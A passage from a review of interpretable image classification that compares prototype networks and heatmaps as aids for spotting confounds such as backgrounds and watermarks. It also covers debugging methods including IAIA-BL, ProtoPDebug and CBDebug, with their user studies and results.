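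Michalski and colleagues let users repair prototypes that mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts from PIP-Net, whose classes can share prototypes, and shows the user the ten patches that activate a prototype most strongly. The user labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. The method then copies the prototype and trains the original to respond to A and the copy to B, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Finally, it adjusts the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

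The researchers tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. An automatic search first selected the ten prototypes per dataset that seemed most inconsistent, and participants decided whether they agreed. They then labeled the patches and judged the prototypes that resulted:

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on labels |
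|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

Accuracy on CUB stayed at 84.3 percent after ten splits. But on a synthetic dataset of cartoon-like birds, accuracy fell as the researchers split more prototypes, so users probably can't keep splitting them without losing accuracy.

The ratings may be too favorable, because participants had just spent several minutes sorting the patches and were asked whether the result was an improvement. The study did not compare their splits with random ones or test whether the new prototypes helped people understand a prediction or catch an error. Agreement was low on cats and dogs. Michalski and colleagues suggest that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which would make a division into A and B partly arbitrary. If users divide the same prototype differently, each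 may need a separate version of the network, and an explanation that suits one person may confuse another.

The choice of backbone may matter more than these repairs. Michalski and colleagues measure purity, the share of a prototype's top patches that show its most common body part. Splitting raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 for the ten selected prototypes. For PIP-Net as a whole, they cite a purity of 0.63 with an older backbone (ResNet-50) and 0.92 with a newer one (ConvNeXt-Tiny). This difference is much larger and required no work from users.

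### Starting from features learned without labels

If sorting images into classes encourages a network to ignore differences that people see, one solution is to use features from a network that learned without class labels. *DisParQ* (October 2026) does this with DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabeled photographs, and leaves it unchanged. DisParQ learns a set of 1,024 prototypes, uses at most 16 of them for any image and assigns every location in the image to exactly one prototype. A separate code records how the part looks in each image, so a single prototype can cover noses of different colors.

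A side experiment in the same paper supports the idea. ProtoQuant, another recent prototype network, normally uses class labels to adapt its backbone before it learns prototypes. When the DisParQ team did this on CUB, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 89.1 percent, but a measure of how cleanly each prototype corresponded to one part of the bird fell from 44.0 to 16.3 percent. Labels may not be the only cause, though, because PIP-Net's prototypes also became less clean when the team adapted its backbone without labels.

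In the developers' user study, described earlier, people matched a prototype to one of four regions in a new image or answered "none of the above". An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's choice, so the study is a fairly direct test of whether people's judgments of similarity match the network's. CFM, the third method in the comparison, finds concepts in a network trained on images and text together.

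| Method | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Varied objects (PartImageNet) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| PIP-Net | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| CFM | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |

DisParQ did best overall, and people also rated its prototypes as more consistent than those of the other two methods. But on birds, its lead over PIP-Net in the matching test was not statistically significant. On the varied objects, people gave all three methods similarly low ratings for consistency, even though they matched DisParQ's prototypes much more accurately than the others. Consistency ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to whether people can predict what a prototype will match.

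Even with DisParQ, people disagreed with the network about three times in ten. The test was also coarse, because people only had to pick the right region from a few candidates. Telling a wing from a head is easier than telling which sparrow species a wing belongs to, which people have to do to check a prediction on CUB.

DisParQ also lacks some of the transparency that made ProtoPNet attractive. ProtoPNet adds up similarity scores, whereas DisParQ feeds its prototypes into another small neural network, which combines them into a description of the whole image for the classifier to use. To estimate how much a part mattered, the developers remove it and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls. This is closer to an explanation added afterwards. People may recognize the parts more easily, but they can no longer check the prediction by adding up the scores.

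That sacrifice may be unnecessary. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) also attach prototypes to a large pretrained network that they leave unchanged, but their model, ProtoFM, still computes each class score as a weighted sum over prototypes. They measured whether each prototype consistently responds to the same body part on synthetic birds, and whether it still responds to that part after they add noise that people can't see. These measures address weaknesses that Hoffmann and colleagues exposed, but they only test whether a prototype responds to the right part, and people might still think two beaks that the model matches look quite different.

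### Measuring similarity without people

Some developers use automatic measures of visual similarity in place of human judgments. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) introduce a model that explains its answer by retrieving three whole training images. They use LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to follow human perception, to score how closely these images resemble the new one. Their model had the best average scores on all five datasets. Kim and Ha say that human judgments would be ideal but were not feasible to collect, and they list their reliance on substitutes as a limitation.

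LPIPS compares images by their encodings in a deep network, so it may share some of the blind spots that the researchers want to detect. It also doesn't distinguish between relevant and irrelevant resemblance. For one bird clinging to a tree trunk, the model retrieved three others in the same position. The shared position makes the images look more alike but doesn't help much to identify the species. In the toy example of the crow over water, a gull over water could score better than a crow over land, so an explanation could score well because of a confound.

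The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. On CUB, the new model's average LPIPS distance was 0.644, compared with 0.679 for ProtoPNet, and nobody tested whether people would notice a 5 percent difference. The comparison may also have been unfair to ProtoPNet, because the version in this study classified only 22.4 percent of the CUB photographs correctly, and a network that performs so badly may have unusually bad prototypes. The three ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for their first experiment reached between 76 and 80 percent.

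Automatic measures sometimes work well. In the study by Michalski and colleagues, an automatic method for sorting patches into two concepts matched users' answers 92 percent of the time on birds and 78 percent on cars. It matched only 54 percent on cats and dogs, but users agreed with each other even less. The researchers needed the human answers to know where the method was reliable and where the question had no clear answer.

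Such answers can be cheap to collect. The typical participant in the DisParQ study took less than nine minutes, or about 17 hours for all 120 people. The 54 participants in the YoursProtoP study together spent about seven hours, and their pay came to roughly £90 at the study's rate of £12.84 an hour.

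## Can people see from an explanation that a model relies on the wrong thing?

A confounded model can be right for the wrong reason, as the toy network is when it classifies a gull over water, so people can't find the confound just by looking for mistakes. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean it will probably do so in any image with the watermark. A heatmap covers only one image, so people have to generalize from it. Selvaraju and colleagues did this when they used Grad-CAM to find the gender bias in their classifier of doctors and nurses, but they had built the classifier themselves.

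### Deciding whether a model is fit to sell

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. They looked at photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, rated whether the model was ready to sell from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

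One model was normal, another had learned from randomly labeled photographs, and a third had lost the weights of its last layer. In a separate test, the normal model had to classify breeds it had never seen. The confounded model had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The heatmaps came from three methods that score individual pixels, whereas Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid. Gradient shows how strongly each pixel affects the class score. SmoothGrad averages these maps over 50 noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a black image gradually turns into the photograph.

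Participants rejected the other faulty models mainly because of their wrong labels, which they could see without a heatmap. The labels would have been little help with the confounded model, because the researchers tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training. Most participants said instead that its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The average ratings were:

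| Heatmap | Normal model | Confounded model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With two of the three heatmap methods, people rated the confounded model at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one, so Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps seems too harsh for this model. With Integrated Gradients, however, people rated it slightly higher than the normal one. Some participants recommended the confounded model despite its heatmaps. The heatmaps may not explain the lower ratings, because the study had no group without them and a series of beagles in front of the same canyon might have looked suspicious anyway.

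### A confound that nobody had mentioned

A second study by some of the same researchers dealt with users who don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag. They planted three confounds in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each went with one class. To check whether a model relied on a confound, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer changed:

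spurious score = P(model predicts the confound's class after the addition | it predicted another class before)

They called a model confounded if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and confound.

A heatmap can highlight such a confound only if the image contains it. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified test image, the heatmap could not reveal the patch because the image did not contain it. Someone who investigates only a model's mistakes may therefore never see the cause.

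A heatmap can also highlight a confound that the model doesn't rely on. Adebayo and colleagues scored heatmaps by their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad's heatmaps scored 0.76 with the confounded model and 0.73 with the normal one, which did not rely on the tag, so a user could easily blame the wrong model. The gap was larger for hand X-rays, at 0.66 and 0.53. For the blurred background, the confounded models' heatmaps scored no more than 0.30, so they hardly revealed the confound even to someone who knew about it.

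The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned one group about possible confounds and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Confounded model, no warning | Confounded model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
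| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the confounded model. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, but someone first has to choose the concept and supply example images of it. People can therefore use it to confirm a suspicion that the model relies on tags, but not to discover this if they hadn't thought of tags.

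SmoothGrad had some effect. Without an explanation, people rated the confounded model at least as highly as the normal one, while with SmoothGrad they rated it a point lower. A rating of 3 means undecided rather than opposed, but an undecided engineer might investigate further. The warning made no difference to SmoothGrad's medians, perhaps because its heatmaps had not made the confound clear enough. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than this.

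*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, that some such explanations may reveal unknown confounds, and proposes an automatic measure to support it. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a person will notice it. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still describes detecting confounds with off-the-shelf explanation tools as challenging, especially when the confounds are complex.

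### Learning to predict a biased classifier

Heatmaps did much better in an experiment from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw any during the tests, so participants could not read the answer off a heatmap. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so people who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would predict its answers badly.

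The group repeated the experiment with two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, and with red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses. About 240 people took part in each version, and each person saw only one kind of explanation. Averaged over the three tests, they predicted the classifier correctly this often:

| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
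|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the biased classifier, raising accuracy by 21 points. The unrelated heatmap didn't help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier and not just from closer attention. On leaves, SmoothGrad's improvement was statistically significant but Grad-CAM's was not. None of the six heatmap methods helped with the foxes.

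Colin and colleagues' explanation, which is close to Rudin's objection, is that heatmaps show where the important evidence is but not what it is. Snow and grass look different, so the location is enough. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. The researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using LPIPS, the automatic measure of visual similarity, and found that heatmaps were less useful when those regions were more alike. This supports their explanation, but the three versions also differed in their networks and photographs, so the correlation can't establish the cause. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) similarly concludes from this work that heatmaps are good enough for finding biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

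This success is compatible with the weaker results of the two earlier rating studies. The participants saw many of the classifier's mistakes, and a husky on snow that it labels a wolf is a strong clue to its rule. They also only had to learn that rule, not say whether it was bad or whether they would reject the model.

### What a prototype shows that a heatmap does not

Prototypes let people review the model itself and not just one prediction, because the network compares every image with the same prototypes. The toy network's four prototypes include a patch of sea, so someone reviewing them can find the confound without seeing a crow over water. With heatmaps, that person would need photographs with water and would have to notice in one after another that the sea matters. The sea prototype also comes from a training photograph, where the confound is present even if the test photographs lack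 it.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) shows the value of such a review with an ordinary network. In one example, a heatmap of a photograph of a safe highlighted a band containing a watermark. The paper's method, CRP, makes a separate heatmap for each of the network's internal channels and finds the training images in which that channel contributed most to the prediction. One channel responded to faint white lettering not only on the safe but also on images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The heatmap of the safe could not have revealed that other classes had the same problem. But the channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, where it was useful, so a reviewer can't always label a pattern good or bad.

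The same paper reports a test with a planted confound, a thick black border around the image. The researchers trained one network to rely on the border and another that did not. Crowd workers, 25 per method, saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had affected the prediction. With CRP's heatmaps and example patches, they were right 89.1 percent of the time when the border had affected the prediction and 72.6 percent when it had not, an average of about 81 percent. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 percent, an average of about 64 percent. Of the five methods tested, participants did best with CRP but rated its explanations the least clear. They knew about the border in advance, so the study doesn't show whether example patches reveal a confound that nobody suspects.

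*CRAFT* (2022) used example patches in the husky-and-wolf test. Its method cuts up the images that an ordinary network assigns to a class, finds a few patterns that recur in the network's encodings of the pieces, and shows the pieces that best represent each pattern. People who saw only these pieces predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.8 percent of the time, about as often as with Grad-CAM. When they also saw where each pattern occurred in the photograph, they were right 94.5 percent of the time. ProtoPNet's explanations also provide both kinds of information. The heatmap scores in *CRAFT* are identical to those of Colin and colleagues and were apparently reused instead of collected from new participants, which makes the comparison with Grad-CAM less secure.

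### Which property, and how many prototypes?

Example patches did not help people predict the network's answers on the fox images. With the full CRAFT explanation, they were right only 52.2 percent of the time, less often than people in the earlier study who saw no explanation. A patch, like a heatmap, shows that an ear matters but not which features of the ear the network uses.

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested this difficulty with computer-generated animals whose color was a planted bias. Users had trouble interpreting the patterns an automatic method found and could not identify the properties that mattered. Color and shape occupy the same part of an image, so highlighting that part can't show which one the model uses. Prototypes should therefore work best for confounds that occupy their own part of the image, such as a watermark or the sea. A confound spread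 over the bird, like the JPEG compression that Hoffmann and colleagues planted, may leave every prototype looking normal.

Reviewing all 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet for CUB also takes time. HIVE's participants spent roughly eight seconds on each pair of patches, including time for instructions. At that pace, looking once at every prototype would take more than four hours. A careful review would take longer. A single patch of a gull's wing against the sea doesn't show whether the network responds to the wing or the water, so the reviewer would have to look at several matching patches.

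Heatmaps don't necessarily require more work. If a confound appears in a share p of a species' photographs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen photographs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a background appears in 80 percent of a species' photographs, a reviewer who checks the heatmaps for two of them has a 96 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Doing this for all 200 species takes 400 heatmaps. For a watermark that appears in 5 percent of the photographs, the reviewer needs 59 per species for a 95 percent chance, which is about as many as CUB contains for each species. A prototype could represent the watermark in a single patch, but only if the network learned a prototype for it. ProtoPNet's training doesn't guarantee this, because the clustering loss is already low if the watermarked photographs also match an ordinary prototype of a head or wing.

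Heatmaps can also be combined across images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reviews a method that measures how much of the highlighted area falls inside a bounding box. On CUB, such a measure could flag species whose heatmaps often highlight the background, so a person would need to inspect only those. So prototypes don't clearly reduce the number of items to review. Their main advantage is that each one already groups similar evidence from many images, whereas a person looking at heatmaps has to find the pattern themselves.

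### Why the separate results do not add up to a comparison

A limited search found no study that gave people both part prototypes and heatmaps for the same planted confound. The border test comes closest, but its explanations, like those in the CRAFT study, were of ordinary networks rather than part-prototype networks. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes new groups of participants for the husky-and-wolf test and lists three methods based on recurring patterns but no heatmap method. Researchers have asked crowd workers to flag confounded prototypes in experiments on repairing part-prototype networks, but the workers' success rates can't be compared directly with those for Grad-CAM in another study.

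Comparing gains across studies doesn't reliably show whether heatmaps or prototypes work better, because the tasks may differ in difficulty. Suppose heatmaps raise detection of a snowy background from 50 to 70 percent in one study, and prototypes raise detection of a small watermark from 50 to 65 percent in another. The gain from heatmaps is five points larger, but the watermark may be harder to find, and prototypes might have reached 90 percent on the snow. Grad-CAM's own results vary by far more than five points within a single study, from a 21-point gain on huskies and wolves to a 6-point loss on foxes. The studies also use different measures, and a rating of 2 out of 5 for a dog classifier can't be converted into a percentage of correct predictions about wolves.

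A fair experiment would train a part-prototype network and an ordinary network with the same backbone on the same confounded photographs. It would randomly assign people to see prototypes, heatmaps or no explanation, and would warn only some of them about possible confounds. It would also include models that don't rely on the confound, to count false alarms. The hardest part might be making the two networks equally dependent on the confound. If adding the confound to a photograph changed one network's answer 95 percent of the time and the other's 60 percent, people might detect the problem more often in the first network just because the confound affected it more.

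## How can a person teach a network to drop a confounded prototype?

A developer who has found a confound can sometimes fix the training data, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they added photographs of female doctors and male nurses. Often no suitable photographs are available, so the developer has to keep the data and change the training to penalize the network for using the wrong evidence. Someone has to identify that evidence by marking pixels or rejecting prototypes.

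### Marking the pixels that should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added such a penalty to the training of ordinary networks. A person supplies a mask M for a training image, with a value of 1 at every pixel that should be irrelevant and 0 everywhere else. On top of its usual loss, the network then minimizes

λ Σ_d (M(d) × ∂S/∂x(d))², where S = Σₖ log pₖ

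x(d) is the value of pixel d, pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the network's output would change if the pixel changed, much like the Gradient heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Training therefore makes the network less sensitive to the marked pixels. Ross and colleagues chose not to require high sensitivity to the right pixels as well, because a network that is already confident may have low sensitivity everywhere.

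They tried this on handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. A small network classified 99.6 percent of the training digits correctly and only 55 percent of the test digits. With masks over the squares in the training images, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

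A second test measured how many masks such a correction takes. It used images of 5 by 5 pixels in two classes, which a network could tell apart by either the corners or three pixels in the top row. Without masks, the network always learned the corners. It needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5 percent of the dataset, to use the top row instead, but 50 were enough if every batch of training images included some of them.

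Developers normally choose a setting like λ by checking accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same confound, the check favors networks that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary classification loss.

### Masks for a ProtoPNet

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted the idea to part prototypes. Their network looks at a breast mass on a mammogram and classifies its edge as spiculated (spiky), indistinct or circumscribed (sharply outlined). An unmodified ProtoPNet had learned to recognize spiculated masses by healthy tissue. A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the edge on 30 mammograms, while the others had only a rectangle around the mass. For each image, IAIA-BL adds the penalty

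Σ ‖M ⊙ H‖ (prototypes of the correct class) + Σ ‖H‖ (all other prototypes)

H is a prototype's heatmap, M is again 1 at the irrelevant pixels, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The loss penalizes prototypes of the correct class for responding outside the marked area and all other prototypes for responding anywhere.

To measure the effect, Barnett and colleagues took the 5 percent of pixels to which a prototype responded most strongly and calculated what share of them lay in the relevant area. The average share inside the mass was 0.94 for IAIA-BL, 0.51 for ProtoPNet and 0.45 for Grad-CAM heatmaps of an ordinary network. On the exact parts of the edge that the radiologist considered relevant, IAIA-BL scored only 0.41, compared with 0.24 for ProtoPNet. IAIA-BL also averages a prototype's best matches instead of using the single best one,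 so the masks may not explain the whole difference. But when the researchers varied the strength of the penalty, networks trained without it scored lower.

### Why one mask does little for other images

A mask records positions in one image but not what they show. Suppose a photograph of a gull has sea along the bottom, and a person marks that strip as irrelevant. In the next photograph, the sea is behind the gull's head, and the same mask would cover its feet. Each photograph therefore needs its own mask. An ordinary network can also become insensitive to the marked pixels in one photograph while still relying on the sea in others.

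Bontempelli and colleagues make this their main objection to masks. It applies less clearly to IAIA-BL, because all images share the same prototypes. Penalizing the sea prototype's response to one photograph also moves the prototype away from similar patches of sea in others. Bontempelli and colleagues show in an appendix that IAIA-BL's penalty imposes constraints similar to those of their own method. The methods still differ in practice, because a mask has an effect only when training reaches the masked image. Ross and colleagues' results with batches suggest that this can matter a great deal.

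A mask over the whole background rules out sea, sky and branches at once, including confounds that the network hasn't learned yet, while rejecting a prototype rules out only what that prototype has matched.

### One round of ProtoPDebug

ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, asks people to judge prototypes. It does more than delete the ones they reject, because another prototype could learn the same confound if training continued. If the developer instead froze the other prototypes and adjusted only their weights, the network might be left without useful prototypes. In one test, both of a species' prototypes had learned the same planted square. When the researchers added a loss that pushed the two apart, one still responded to the square and the other captured nothing useful.

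Each round starts by showing the user the training images that a prototype matches most strongly, five per prototype for birds and ten for X-rays, with the matching area highlighted. The user sees several images because a single patch can be ambiguous. In Bontempelli and colleagues' software, the user can forbid the patch, move on to the next one, or mark the patch as worth remembering.

A forbidden patch is saved as a cut-out, a small picture of the confound without the rest of the photograph. In the released software, the user has to crop and save the selected patches by hand. The backbone encodes the cut-out as a vector, and ProtoPDebug adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The list can apply to one class or to all of them. For example, a user could forbid snow for wolves but allow it for a class called "winter", and could forbid a watermark for every class because it is irrelevant to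 all of them.

Once the user has gone through all the prototypes, the network trains further with two additional losses, and a new round begins. The process ends when the user finds no more confounds.

### Forgetting and remembering

The two losses use the same similarity score as ProtoPNet, written here as s:

forgetting loss = (1/K) Σ_y max s(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1/K) Σ_y min s(p, r)

K is the number of classes. For each class y, p stands for any of its prototypes, f for any of its forbidden patches and r for any of its remembered patches. The network minimizes

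ProtoPNet's own loss + λ_f × forgetting loss + λ_r × remembering loss

Suppose a user of the toy network forbids a patch of sea for gulls. If the sea prototype is at a squared distance of 0.01 from this patch, its score is about 4.6. The gull's head prototype, at a squared distance of 10, scores 0.1. Only the higher score counts, and the user has forbidden nothing for crows, so the forgetting loss is 4.6 / 2 = 2.3. With the λ_f of 100 used in the bird experiments, the penalty would be 230. The ordinary classification loss for the misclassified crow over water is only about 2.3, so keeping the sea prototype would do little to reduce the total loss. Moving it to a squared distance of 10 would cut the penalty to about 5.

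Taking the maximum over all of a class's prototypes guards against relapse. If the head prototype later shifts toward representing the sea, it becomes the closest match to the forbidden patch and is penalized too. The list of forbidden patches also carries over from round to round, whereas deleting a prototype leaves no record of what was wrong with it. But the protection only covers patches that the network encodes similarly to a forbidden one, so forbidding a patch of calm water might not prevent a prototype of breaking waves.

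The remembering loss pulls together the prototype and the remembered patch that match least. It is meant to preserve useful prototypes while the network drops bad ones. As written, though, the formula pushes every prototype of a class toward every remembered patch, so a user who marks both a head and a wing could make the two prototypes harder to tell apart. Bontempelli and colleagues turned this loss off for the birds and used it only late in the X-ray experiment.

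They made two other changes to the usual training. They froze the embedding layers, which encode the image, to push the network toward changing its prototypes. They also turned off projection, the step that makes each prototype identical to the encoding of a real patch, because it pulled prototypes toward the confounds and would have put the uncorrected ProtoPNet at a disadvantage. Without projection, a prototype no longer corresponds exactly to any patch, so the user has to infer its meaning from the images it matches best.

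### Colored squares in three species

The first experiment used five bird species, with two prototypes each. The researchers added a colored square at a random position to the training photographs of three species, using a different color for each species. They left the test photographs unchanged. ProtoPDebug received one example of each square. IAIA-BL received three masks in one version and masks for 5, 20 or 100 percent of the training images in the others.

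The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. All methods scored close to 1 on the training photographs, so the problem was not visible there. On the test photographs, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained without the squares. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with a mask on every training image, IAIA-BL scored below the ProtoPNet trained without the squares.

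This is strong evidence that a few examples of a confound can be enough, at least for a simple one that always looks the same. It is weaker evidence against masks, because IAIA-BL may have been hard to tune for this task. The researchers tried four weights for its penalty and kept the one that did best on the test photographs, which should have favored IAIA-BL, but they report that different weights gave inconsistent results. Masks on the training images were enough for Ross and colleagues' digits, although their network was much smaller and used a different penalty.

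The researchers in this experiment knew about the squares and supplied all the feedback before training began, and no user inspected any prototypes. The experiment therefore tested whether feedback can prevent a network from learning a known confound. In some runs, ProtoPDebug still learned a confound that was not on its list, the water behind the birds.

### Natural backgrounds and lay judges

The second experiment had real users and confounds that nobody had planted. To find species with misleading backgrounds, the researchers cut the birds out of the test photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds of other species. They compared a ProtoPNet trained on whole photographs with one trained on birds alone, kept the 20 species whose F1 scores differed most between the two models, and debugged the five worst.

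Each round used ten new laypeople recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They saw one highlighted patch at a time and decided whether it covered some part of the bird or only background. If at least 80 percent chose background, the patch went on the forbidden list. Participants took an average of six seconds per image, and their agreement was 96 percent.

In the first round, 19 of 97 patches showed only background, including branches for two species and sky for a third. After the first correction, the network mostly avoided these backgrounds but began to use the sea for the albatross. Six of 74 patches showed background in the second round and three of 78 in the third. The process then ended because a prototype passed if its best match was free of confounds, even if a weaker match was not.

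The next table compares the original ProtoPNet with the corrected one. The last two columns show attribution precision, the share of a prototype's strongest response that falls on the bird, averaged over the two prototypes of each species.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
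| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| **Average** | **0.56** | **0.69** | **0.72** | **0.90** |

Bontempelli and colleagues report that average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The 0.68 matches the average for only the first prototype of each species. The average over all ten prototypes is 0.72, but the improvement is substantial from either starting point. About four-fifths of the total gain in F1 came from the flycatcher and the violetear, the two species whose prototypes had responded most to the background. The sparrow's prototypes also moved onto the bird, but its F1 hardly changed, so a prototype can show part of the right bird without helping to distinguish it from other species.

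Participants agreed so often because the question was easy. The instructions had already told them to look for background, so they did not have to discover a confound or judge whether the network relied on it. They also earned a bonus for agreeing with one another, but with such an easy question the safest way to agree was probably to answer correctly. Harder questions get less consistent answers, as Michalski and colleagues found when people sorted the patches of mixed prototypes for cats and dogs.

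### Chest X-rays

In the third experiment, a network had to classify chest X-rays as showing COVID-19 or no disease. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and the test images came from two other collections. Earlier work had found that networks trained on such data rely on annotations and on traces of how each hospital takes its images. Members of the researchers' lab gave the feedback and marked only obvious confounds, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body.

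F1 on the test images rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over three corrections. The remembering loss contributed to this increase. When the researchers repeated the last two rounds without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. Confounds are so common in these images that training may need to indicate which features to use as well as which to avoid.

The score doubled, but from a low starting point. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If the reported F1 is the average over the two classes, a program that called every image positive would score 0.26, the same as the uncorrected network. That fits the researchers' remark that the uncorrected network predicted COVID-19 too often. A coin toss would score about 0.49. Debugging therefore seems to have turned a useless classifier into one slightly better than chance, which is progress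 but far from a usable diagnosis. Bontempelli and colleagues call the medical evaluation preliminary and expect that an expert who could say which parts of the lungs matter would improve the results further.

### Using the same verdicts to reweight the data

A verdict on a prototype doesn't have to become a penalty on prototypes. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, use it to change how much each training image counts. Their method, CBDebug, works with part-prototype networks and with models that classify images by concepts described in words. After the user rejects a concept, CBDebug measures how strongly it appears in every training image. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real combinations of concept strength and class label from combinations in which the labels have been shuffled. If the classifier gives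 an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose the training set contains 100 gulls, 90 of them over water, and 100 crows, ten of them over water. Gulls over water make up 45 percent of the photographs but would make up 25 percent if the labels were random, so each gets a weight of 25 / 45 = 0.56. Gulls over land make up 5 percent instead of 25, so each gets a weight of 5. Weighting the crows the same way makes water equally common in both classes, so it no longer helps to tell them apart.

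A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters typical images, for example by adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water. Enouen and Galhotra report that the method outperformed earlier retraining methods, including those for part-prototype networks, and raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of images by up to 26 percent over the original model.

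Reweighting needs training images that are exceptions to the confound. If every gull in the training set were over water, there would be no gulls over land to emphasize, and the correction would depend entirely on the altered images. The experiment with colored squares shows that ProtoPDebug does not need exceptions. It can also forbid a patch for one class and allow it for another, while CBDebug removes a concept from the whole task.

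### From five species to two hundred

The test covered only five species with two prototypes each, but the method is meant for networks as large as the standard ProtoPNet for CUB. These five species also had the most misleading backgrounds, so a typical species would probably improve less. One person judging all 249 patches from the three rounds at six seconds each would need about 25 minutes. At the same rate, all 200 species would take about 17 hours with two prototypes each and 83 hours with the standard ten. Retraining would add to the delay and may not be reliable at this scale. When Donnelly and colleagues ran ProtoPDebug on 200 species with feedback from 31 laypeople, it took 94 minutes on average, and the change in accuracy averaged +0.8 points with a standard deviation of 10.4.

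The number of rounds is also hard to predict, because forbidding one confound can lead the network to another that was not visible before, as happened with the albatross. Three rounds were enough for five species, but a dataset with many overlapping confounds might need more.

Feedback on prototypes also depends on the user recognizing the problem. Laypeople can tell a bird from a branch, but they probably could not tell healthy breast tissue from the edge of a mass. Even an expert would have trouble noticing the JPEG compression that Hoffmann and colleagues planted. Participants would see a patch that covers the bird and would accept the confounded prototype.

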